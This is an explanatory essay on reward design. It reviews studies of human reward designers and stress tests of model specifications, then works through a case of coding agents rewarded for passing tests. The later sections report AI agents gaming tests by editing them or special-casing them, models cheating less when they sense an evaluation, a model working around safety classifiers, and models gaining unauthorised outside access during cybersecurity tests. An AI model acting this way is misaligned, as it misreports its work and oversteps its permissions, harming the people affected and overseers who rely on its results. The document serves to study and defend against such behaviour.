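Published work rarely contains even the basic facts about a reward's design. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten papers on autonomous driving and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. For the other nine, they had to ask the researchers. Knox and colleagues suggest that writing out these details may help designers notice problems.

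Asking designers to think aloud gives a much fuller record but takes a lot of work. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) did this with 30 experts in one-hour sessions while an experimenter took notes. They condensed the transcripts into 990 short summaries, then into 212 detailed themes, and then into ten broader ones. A team could get part of the benefit by logging the environment, the settings and the reward each time a designer tries something, along with a line about what the designer was looking for.

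### What experts missed in a small grid

The same study shows how often designers make mistakes on cases they were asked to consider. The experts designed a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a game in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

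The task was to write a reward that worked wherever the food and water were. Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward, so poor training could not explain a failure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) did when they were as far apart as possible.

One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step. A round trip to food three steps away takes about 17 steps: three to get there, about ten of eating before thirst returns, three back and one to drink. The trip earns about 11 points, compared with 8.5 for 17 steps of drinking.

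If the food is nine steps away, the round trip takes about 29 steps and earns about 14 points, roughly what drinking would earn in that time. On 61% of its trips, the agent also becomes thirsty before it arrives, so the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and go hungry. During the session, the same participant had remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water. Notes of the session would have shown that the participant had considered this fault, even though the submitted reward has it.

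Booth and colleagues trace many such errors to how the experts thought about rewards. Most (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and chose numbers to match, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. They had considered each state but not which whole runs would earn the most reward. A record of what a designer considered should therefore list runs, since a list of states would have looked complete here.

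The record also needs to include the learning algorithm. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them abandoned a reward with which an algorithm called DDQN averaged about 28 steps without hunger per game, and submitted one with which it averaged 0.2. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed while learning from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (correlation 0.07). These results show that a designer's approval of an agent's behaviour applies to the reward and the algorithm together. They don't show that the rejected rewards were more correct, because a reward can express the goal correctly and still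 be hard to learn from.

### Writing a separate reward for each environment

Designers who tune one reward for several environments often fix the behavior in one and break it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment. It treats each one as evidence about a single true reward, using the model of the designer from inverse reward design.

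For example, in the six-cell world, any grass weight below −3 leads to the detour on the original map. On the map where the detour crosses six dirt cells, any grass weight above −6 leads to the direct route. A designer who wants those two routes could write −10 for the first map and 0 for the second. Neither weight works on both maps, but together they show that the true weight lies between −6 and −3.

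Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on a grid and 60 people tuning a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average than joint design, and the resulting rewards lost 69.8% less true reward in new environments. The participants were online workers who could see the path the robot was supposed to take, so the study didn't test whether designers know what they want.

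Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two or all five, it did about as well as joint design. Separate design also leaves a better record of which situations the designer considered, because it links each set of weights to the environment the designer chose them for.

The designer may have learned less than the number of environments in that record suggests. When many different rewards produced the desired path in an environment, participants finished sooner, but their rewards did worse in new environments. If any grass weight below −3 gives the right route on each of fifty maps, the designer learns little more about the grass weight from checking all fifty than from checking one.

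### Choosing the next case to consider

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have a program choose which environment the designer should look at next. It starts with a distribution over true rewards, based on the rewards the designer has written so far. For each candidate environment, it predicts how the designer might revise the reward after seeing the result, and how much uncertainty would then remain. It proposes the environment with the largest expected reduction:

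information from M = H(w) − average of H(w | the designer's reward for M)

Here M is the candidate environment, w the true weights and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy is 2 bits if four rewards are equally likely and 0 if only one remains possible.

The four candidate rewards for the six-cell world in the previous section had probabilities of 32.6%, 32.6%, 32.6% and 2.1%. Suppose the designer's answer is always correct but reveals only which route is right. On another copy of the original map, only the unlikely candidate, which treats grass as harmless, favours the direct route, so the expected information gain is 0.15 bits. On the map with lava, one of the likely candidates favours the detour and the other three favour the direct route. The expected gain there is 0.91 bits, so the program would show the designer the map with lava.

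He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that must merge into the left lane past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features. In each round, the program compares 64 environments using 500 sampled rewards. This requires solving about 32,000 planning problems and takes about four minutes.

In the main study, 14 robotics experts produced 36 reward designs over four rounds. The next environment was chosen by the information rule, at random or by difficulty, where an environment counted as harder the closer the other cars and cones were. He and Dragan judged the results by seven violations, none of which was part of the reward: driving too fast, driving too slowly, uncomfortable control, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. The designs made with the information rule had the fewest violations on average in new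 environments.

Choosing hard-looking cases worked less well because they tended to resemble each other, and earlier revisions had probably solved them already. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with only two other cars. In others, the car narrowly avoided a collision without committing any of the seven violations, so a search for violations would have missed them.

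The experts all came from He and Dragan's own institution, and the task was a simplified simulation. The method also needs a large set of environments that includes the kinds the car will encounter in use. A designer can add features along the way, but the rule cannot find a problem that none of the candidate rewards can represent. If every candidate gave lava a weight of 0, a map with lava would provide no information about lava, so the program would not propose the map for that purpose.

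### Ranking runs before tuning the reward

A designer can also record which situations they considered by ranking runs, and then compute how well a reward agrees with the ranking. Two small studies have tested the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, described earlier, as an aid to designers. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the game Hungry Thirsty. They saw clips of 12 runs, ranked by the game's true score as a stand-in for an expert's judgement. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they had only the rewards and the ranked clips, and 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's coefficient.

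For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 other practitioners tuned eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips with an expert's preferences, and the returns that their current weights gave to each run. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With such small groups, the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't.

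In both studies, participants with and without the coefficient were given the same ranked runs, so a record of which runs they considered would not have distinguished good rewards from bad ones. Considering a run helped much more when the designer could see how well the reward agreed with the expert's judgments.

The choice of runs still limits what a designer can find. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that runs from only one part of the state and action space may not reveal errors elsewhere. It recommends collecting qualitatively different behaviours, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

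### Stress tests of published specifications

For language models, the designer often writes a long document instead of a formula. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how OpenAI's models should behave. If a model scores answers against such a document during training, the document becomes part of a designed reward.

OpenAI also publishes a partial record of the cases its staff have considered. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, or fewer than three per clause. Most are simple everyday requests. Each has a note on what counts as compliance, and researchers reviewed both the conversations and the notes. The collection leaves out images and agentic tasks, which OpenAI tests separately.

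Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that model specs handle badly. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. Twelve models from four companies then answered the requests. In a varied set of about 300,000 requests, most of the models took substantially different positions on more than 70,000.

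Three of the twelve models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also judged whether answers from the five OpenAI models, including o3, complied with the Model Spec. The table shows the share of requests on which all five complied and the share on which none clearly did.

| Requests | All five complied | None clearly complied |
|---|---|---|
| Random conflicts between values | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
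| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues reason that when five models try different approaches, at least one approach should usually comply with a clear document. If none does, the document may be at fault. In one case, a user asked for information that could be dangerous but might serve legitimate research. Answering conflicted with the safety rules, and refusing conflicted with the instruction to assume good intentions.

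They also found gaps. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested safer means of self-defence, but the judges found every answer compliant, including those that only refused. A reward based on compliance would therefore not favour the more helpful refusals. The judges often disagreed about what the document requires, and any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers.

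Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that disagreement among models is indirect evidence. Models may disagree because their training differs, and if they all resolve a contradiction in the same way, the test shows no disagreement at all. Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text itself. They split the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition for when it applies and a requirement for what the model must do. Two rules are inconsistent if they have equal authority and some possible situation triggers both, but no answer can satisfy both. (If one rule has higher authority, the document already says which wins.)

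The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs, so the researchers grouped related rules into 32 sets and had a language model search each set. It reported 13 possible inconsistencies, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for comments on code that contains a syntax error and wants only code back. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, while another requires code that runs. Each rule is sensible for the cases it was probably written for. The conflict appears only when both apply, so a list of the cases considered for each rule separately would not reveal it.

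Better compliance does not repair such faults, because a model that follows a document more closely also follows its mistakes. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) reports that Claude models' violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6.

### Rules meant for cases nobody imagined

People often write general rules because they cannot list every case. If the contract for peas required them to be "fit to eat", it would cover rot, mould and insects even if neither party had thought of insects. The reward for checkmate likewise covers positions that its designer never considered.

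A defender of the criterion can answer that the designer considered what makes a position a win, and that this is what matters. That answer works for checkmate because the rules determine whether any position is checkmate. It works less well for a word such as "just". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that an instruction to be just is vague enough to leave a model's behaviour in new situations uncertain. It proposes adding human decisions about cases from many contexts and cultures, so that the model can learn what the principle means from examples.

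Whether a rule applies beyond the cases its designer imagined depends on its content. The designer can test this by giving an unfamiliar case and the rule to several people who didn't write it. If they agree on the answer, the rule more plausibly applies beyond the imagined cases. If they don't, the designer needs to decide the case and add it to the record.

### Whose attention counts when a model writes the reward

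In some systems, people hardly consider the reward at all. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method in which a person supplies a short description of the task and the environment and, optionally, an objective. One language model then plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, decide which objectives the program can measure, and write the features as code.

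A transcript of such a discussion is usually far more complete than a human designer's notes. But it doesn't show that a person with a stake in the result has considered any of it. If the models discuss icy pavements and choose a penalty, the person responsible may still want a different one. The models' choice should count as a proposal unless someone reviews it.

Changing the model that applies a document can also change the reward, even if the text stays the same. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that different models can reach different verdicts from the same written principles. A judging model's own preferences can determine which principles matter, which missing criteria it adds and how it settles conflicts. The people who wrote the principles may have considered none of those choices.

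A separate reviewer can help. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a paper on machine-checked software fixes, uses an auditing agent that tries to describe a concrete scenario in which a formal specification departs from the original request. The paper argues that the agent that wrote the specification is a poor judge of such departures because it has already settled on an interpretation. The same reasoning applies to a designer who reviews their own reward.

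### Directing attention where it is missing

These objections mostly concern attention as a record of what the designer has already considered. Its defenders can reply that a team can also decide what to consider next. The program by He and Dragan and the stress test by Zhang and colleagues both look for situations in which plausible alternatives, either candidate rewards or trained models, disagree. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) applies the idea earlier in the process. People work through the outcomes they care about, then choose between options, and each choice narrows the range of possible weights.

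There is better evidence for directing a designer's attention to particular cases than for trusting a reward only in the cases its designer considered. He and Dragan found that the choice of cases affected how well the finished reward worked. Booth and colleagues compared near and far corners rather than layouts that a participant had and had not considered, so their results don't measure how much safer a reward is in the cases its designer considered. All these studies of reward designers used small or simulated tasks, and none followed a reward into real use.

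For now, if a situation is missing from the record, that is a reason to check the reward there, especially if training could make the situation common. Even if a situation is on the record, the reward deserves trust there only if someone has also written down the right behaviour and confirmed that the reward favours it.

A team can test whether a log of the situations it considered during design helps to show where the reward can be trusted. Someone who hasn't seen the log judges whether the reward favours the right behaviour in a sample of later runs. Suppose it favours the wrong behaviour in 8 of 40 runs (20%) from unlogged situations and 8 of 160 (5%) from logged ones. The log then helps to show where the reward needs checking. If both rates were about 8%, the log wouldn't help.

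## A worked case: a coding agent rewarded for passing tests

A coding agent is a language model that edits a program's files and runs commands. The files are in a repository, usually with tests, which are short programs that check whether part of the code gives the expected result. A simple designed reward gives the agent 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward depends on whether the change does what the user asked without causing damage elsewhere. Passing the tests only correlates with this, though often strongly.

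### How often agents pass without doing the task

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of two sets of tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, the other. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. The model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have made cheating easier. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. METR warns that its counts may be much too low, because each of its two ways of finding cheating missed cases that the other caught.

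Misunderstanding the user's intention does not explain all of this. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed that intention, o3 answered "no" every time. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

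Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made cheating easier to count. They changed the tests in established coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by violating them. In one version they changed the expected result of a single test, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real repositories with many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed result and 54% of those with an added test. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with a changed result. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that satisfied the tests without following the instructions.

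Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the short problems. With contradictory tests, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. The strictest wording told the agent to stop and explain any faulty test, which may be why it helped more than METR's requests not to cheat.

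Anthropic includes results from impossible coding tasks in its system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. The table combines figures from *Reward Hacking*, which summarizes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and the website All Things How, which covered the card for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Cheating rate by default | With an instruction against cheating |
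|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 was no less inclined to cheat than Opus 4.6 by default, but it responded much better to the instruction.

Cheating rates have fallen further since. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from a benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

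These low rates may not carry over to ordinary use. In one honeypot, adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On a separate task with a flawed scoring program, Fable 5.2 still tailored its solution to the cases used for scoring. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Nobody has published how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed its behaviour overall.

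Rewarding a model for cheating can cause harm beyond bad code. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored worse on separate tests of misaligned behaviour. In a comparison run that penalised cheating, those scores did not get worse.

### Four situations

Suppose a team trained an agent to fix bugs in Python repositories, rewarding it for passing tests, and now wants to use the same reward elsewhere. The team can estimate data support by measuring how closely the new tasks resemble the recorded ones, using one of the substitutes for support in text. For feature coverage, it has listed four features: the programming language, the kind of bug, the size of the change and the number of tests. Its log of the designer's attention records which cases someone examined and settled.

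| Situation | Data support | Feature coverage | Designer's attention | Does passing deserve the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug fix like those in training | Trust | Trust | Trust | Usually |
| Familiar task whose tests can pass without a fix | Trust | Trust, unless the list includes ways to pass without a fix | Trust, unless someone looked for such ways | No, if the agent skips the fix |
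| Unfamiliar language with sound tests | Distrust | Distrust, because the language is new | Distrust, unless someone settled the rule for every language | Yes |
| Side effects outside the repository | Trust, if the record covers only the repository | Trust, unless the list includes outside effects | Trust, if the team believes the agent is isolated | No, if the effects do harm |

In one example of the ordinary bug fix, a calendar program gives wrong dates in leap years. The tests try several leap years, and the agent cannot edit them. All three criteria favour trusting the reward, and it is usually right. The team can check that the tests fail on the unrepaired program and pass on a known good repair. Zhong and colleagues similarly checked that both the original repair and an empty change failed their impossible SWE-bench tasks. They discarded 8.8% of the tasks with one changed result and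 3.4% of those with contradictory tests because the original repair or the empty change passed. A language model had written the changes to the tests, so a team that generates its tests this way should expect some to be faulty.

Now suppose the tests check only 29 February 2024. The agent can pass by adding an exception for that date and leave the calendar wrong in every other leap year. The task looks familiar, so data support gives no warning. Comparing whole runs might flag the exception at first, but not for long if the team adds the agent's own runs to the record. Feature coverage also misses the problem, because the team's list includes the bug and the size of the test suite but not whether the tests can distinguish a repair from an exception. The designer's attention helps only if someone asked how an agent could pass without repairing the program.

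Here the team should improve the reward before deciding how far to trust it. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agent, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but agents did worse on the original tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored that performance and kept them from cheating by editing the tests, though they could still write code that treated particular tests as special cases. METR recommends closing a loophole in the scoring program over punishing the agent when a monitor catches it cheating, because punishment can teach the agent to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

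Suppose the unfamiliar language is OCaml, which the training tasks never used. The tests run the program on a wide range of dates and compare its output with a published calendar. The correct dates don't depend on the language, so the reward is as reliable as it was for Python. The agent may be worse at writing OCaml, but if its program gives wrong dates, it will fail the tests and earn nothing, as it should. Using data support to judge the reward confuses doubt about the agent's ability with doubt about the reward. Using feature coverage leads to the same mistake because the list of features includes the language, which affects how hard the task is but not what counts as success.

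The tests have to be sound, though. If the team set up the OCaml tests badly, the command that runs them might report success without running any. Someone who knows OCaml should put a deliberate mistake in the program and see whether the tests fail.

In the last situation, the calendar program also sends reminders to customers. While working on the bug, the agent runs the program and sends thousands of wrong reminders. It then fixes the dates, and every test passes. The tests check only the finished program, so the reward is wrong however well they cover the code.

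Agents have done worse things during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. A log of the designer's attention might have wrongly listed internet access as considered and settled. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident.

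Knowing about the connection does not remove the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The models in all these tests ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the figure does not show how often a coding agent would do this while fixing a bug. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to operational security failures and partly to the models, including their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A reward based only on test results gives an agent no reason to avoid such actions.

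Data support gives the right answer only for the ordinary bug fix. The other two criteria can be right in more cases, but only if someone has already listed the relevant property or examined the relevant case.

### Trust, ask or abstain

When a run passes, the team can trust the reward and accept the change, ask someone who knows the program to review it, or abstain and discard the run. The best choice depends on the chance p that the reward is wrong for that run.

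As an illustration, suppose that accepting a change gains 1 if the reward is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. Asking costs 0.5, and the reviewer is always correct, so the team accepts every good change and rejects every bad one. The average results are

trust: (1 − p) · 1 − p · 20 = 1 − 21p

ask: (1 − p) · 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 − p

abstain: 0

Trusting is better than asking when 1 − 21p is greater than 0.5 − p, that is, when p is below 2.5%. Between 2.5% and 50% the team should ask, and above 50% it should abstain, because the reviewer would reject too many changes for review to be worthwhile.

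METR's three figures for o3 happen to fall into the three ranges. If the chance of error were 0.7%, as on HCAST, trusting would bring 0.85 per run and asking 0.49. At 30%, the approximate rate on RE-Bench, trusting would lose 5.3 per run and asking would still bring 0.2. On the task where o3 cheated in every run, the team should abstain until it has repaired the scoring. (METR counted attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so its rates are not exactly the chance that a high score is wrong.)

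The gain of 1 has no effect on the choice between trusting and asking, since the team collects it either way when the reward is right. What matters is the cost of asking divided by the loss:

trust without asking if p < cost of asking / loss

The next table keeps the cost at 0.5 and varies the loss. The last column shows how many passing runs the team would have to check, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that p is below the threshold.

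| Loss if the reward is wrong | Trust without asking if p is below | Checks without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 119 |
| 200 | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 11,982 |

A loss of 2 might represent a mistake in a prototype, and a loss of 2,000 the destruction of a customer's records. In the second case, hardly any team could check enough runs to justify trusting the reward, so the team should ask a reviewer every time or remove the agent's access to the records. The team also has to ask before the agent acts, because a reviewer who reads the finished code cannot recall a message or restore a deleted file.

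One review can sometimes resolve the doubt about many runs. If 100 OCaml tasks use the same test suite, and the only doubt is whether that suite is sound, a single review costs 0.005 per task. At a loss of 20 per task, reviewing the suite is better than trusting it if the chance that it is unsound is above 0.025%.

A language-model monitor could replace the reviewer. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Suppose a monitor catches half of the bad changes and never rejects a good one. At a cost of 0.5, the monitor is never the best choice, because trusting is better when p is below about 4.8% and abstaining is better above that. At a cost of 0.05, the monitor is the best of the three choices when p is between 0.5% and 8.6%.

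A team can also let the agent stop and flag a task for a human when it finds an error in the task. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small drop in performance on the original tasks. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, so a team should measure its effect on their own agent before relying on it.

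### Where the chance of error comes from

None of the three criteria gives a value for p. A team could turn a run's familiarity, its feature-uncertainty score or the log of the designer's attention into a number between 0 and 1, but that number would not measure how often passing runs don't deserve their reward.

Published cheating rates do not supply p either. GPT-5's 54% applies to tasks that no honest agent could pass, and most real tasks are presumably not like that. Suppose an agent honestly passes 80% of the tasks with sound tests and cheats its way through 54% of the impossible ones. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, about 1.4% of its passing runs are cheats, so trusting beats asking at a loss of 20. If 5% are impossible, the share rises to 3.4%, and the team should ask. The team therefore also needs to know how many of its tests are faulty, which depends on the tests and not on the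 agent. (The calculation leaves out shortcuts on tasks that the agent could have solved honestly, which would raise both figures.)

The setting matters as much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, took the shortcut in 57% of runs of peralice's honeypot. The two figures measure different behaviour under different incentives to cheat, and neither is the chance that a passing test is wrong in another team's repository.

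To estimate p, the team must draw a random sample of passing runs from the situation in question and have someone judge them without relying on the tests. The runs should come from the trained agent, since training changes which shortcuts it uses, and preferably from real work, since an agent may behave better when it recognises a test. Finding no errors is weaker evidence if the reviewers could have missed them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its own tests that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

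The team can also use such a sample to estimate how much a warning from one of the criteria raises the chance that a run is wrong. Suppose that 1% of passing runs are wrong, and that a criterion flags 60% of the wrong runs and 10% of the right ones. A flagged run then has a 5.7% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one 0.4%. If the loss is 20, the team should ask about the flagged runs and trust the rest.

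The same calculation can show that a criterion is misleading. Suppose that most errors come from familiar tasks with weak tests, while most unfamiliar tasks have sound ones. Data support might then flag only 5% of the wrong runs and 10% of the right ones. A flagged run would have a 0.5% chance of being wrong, about half the rate of the others, so a team that reviewed only the flagged runs would be checking the safer ones.
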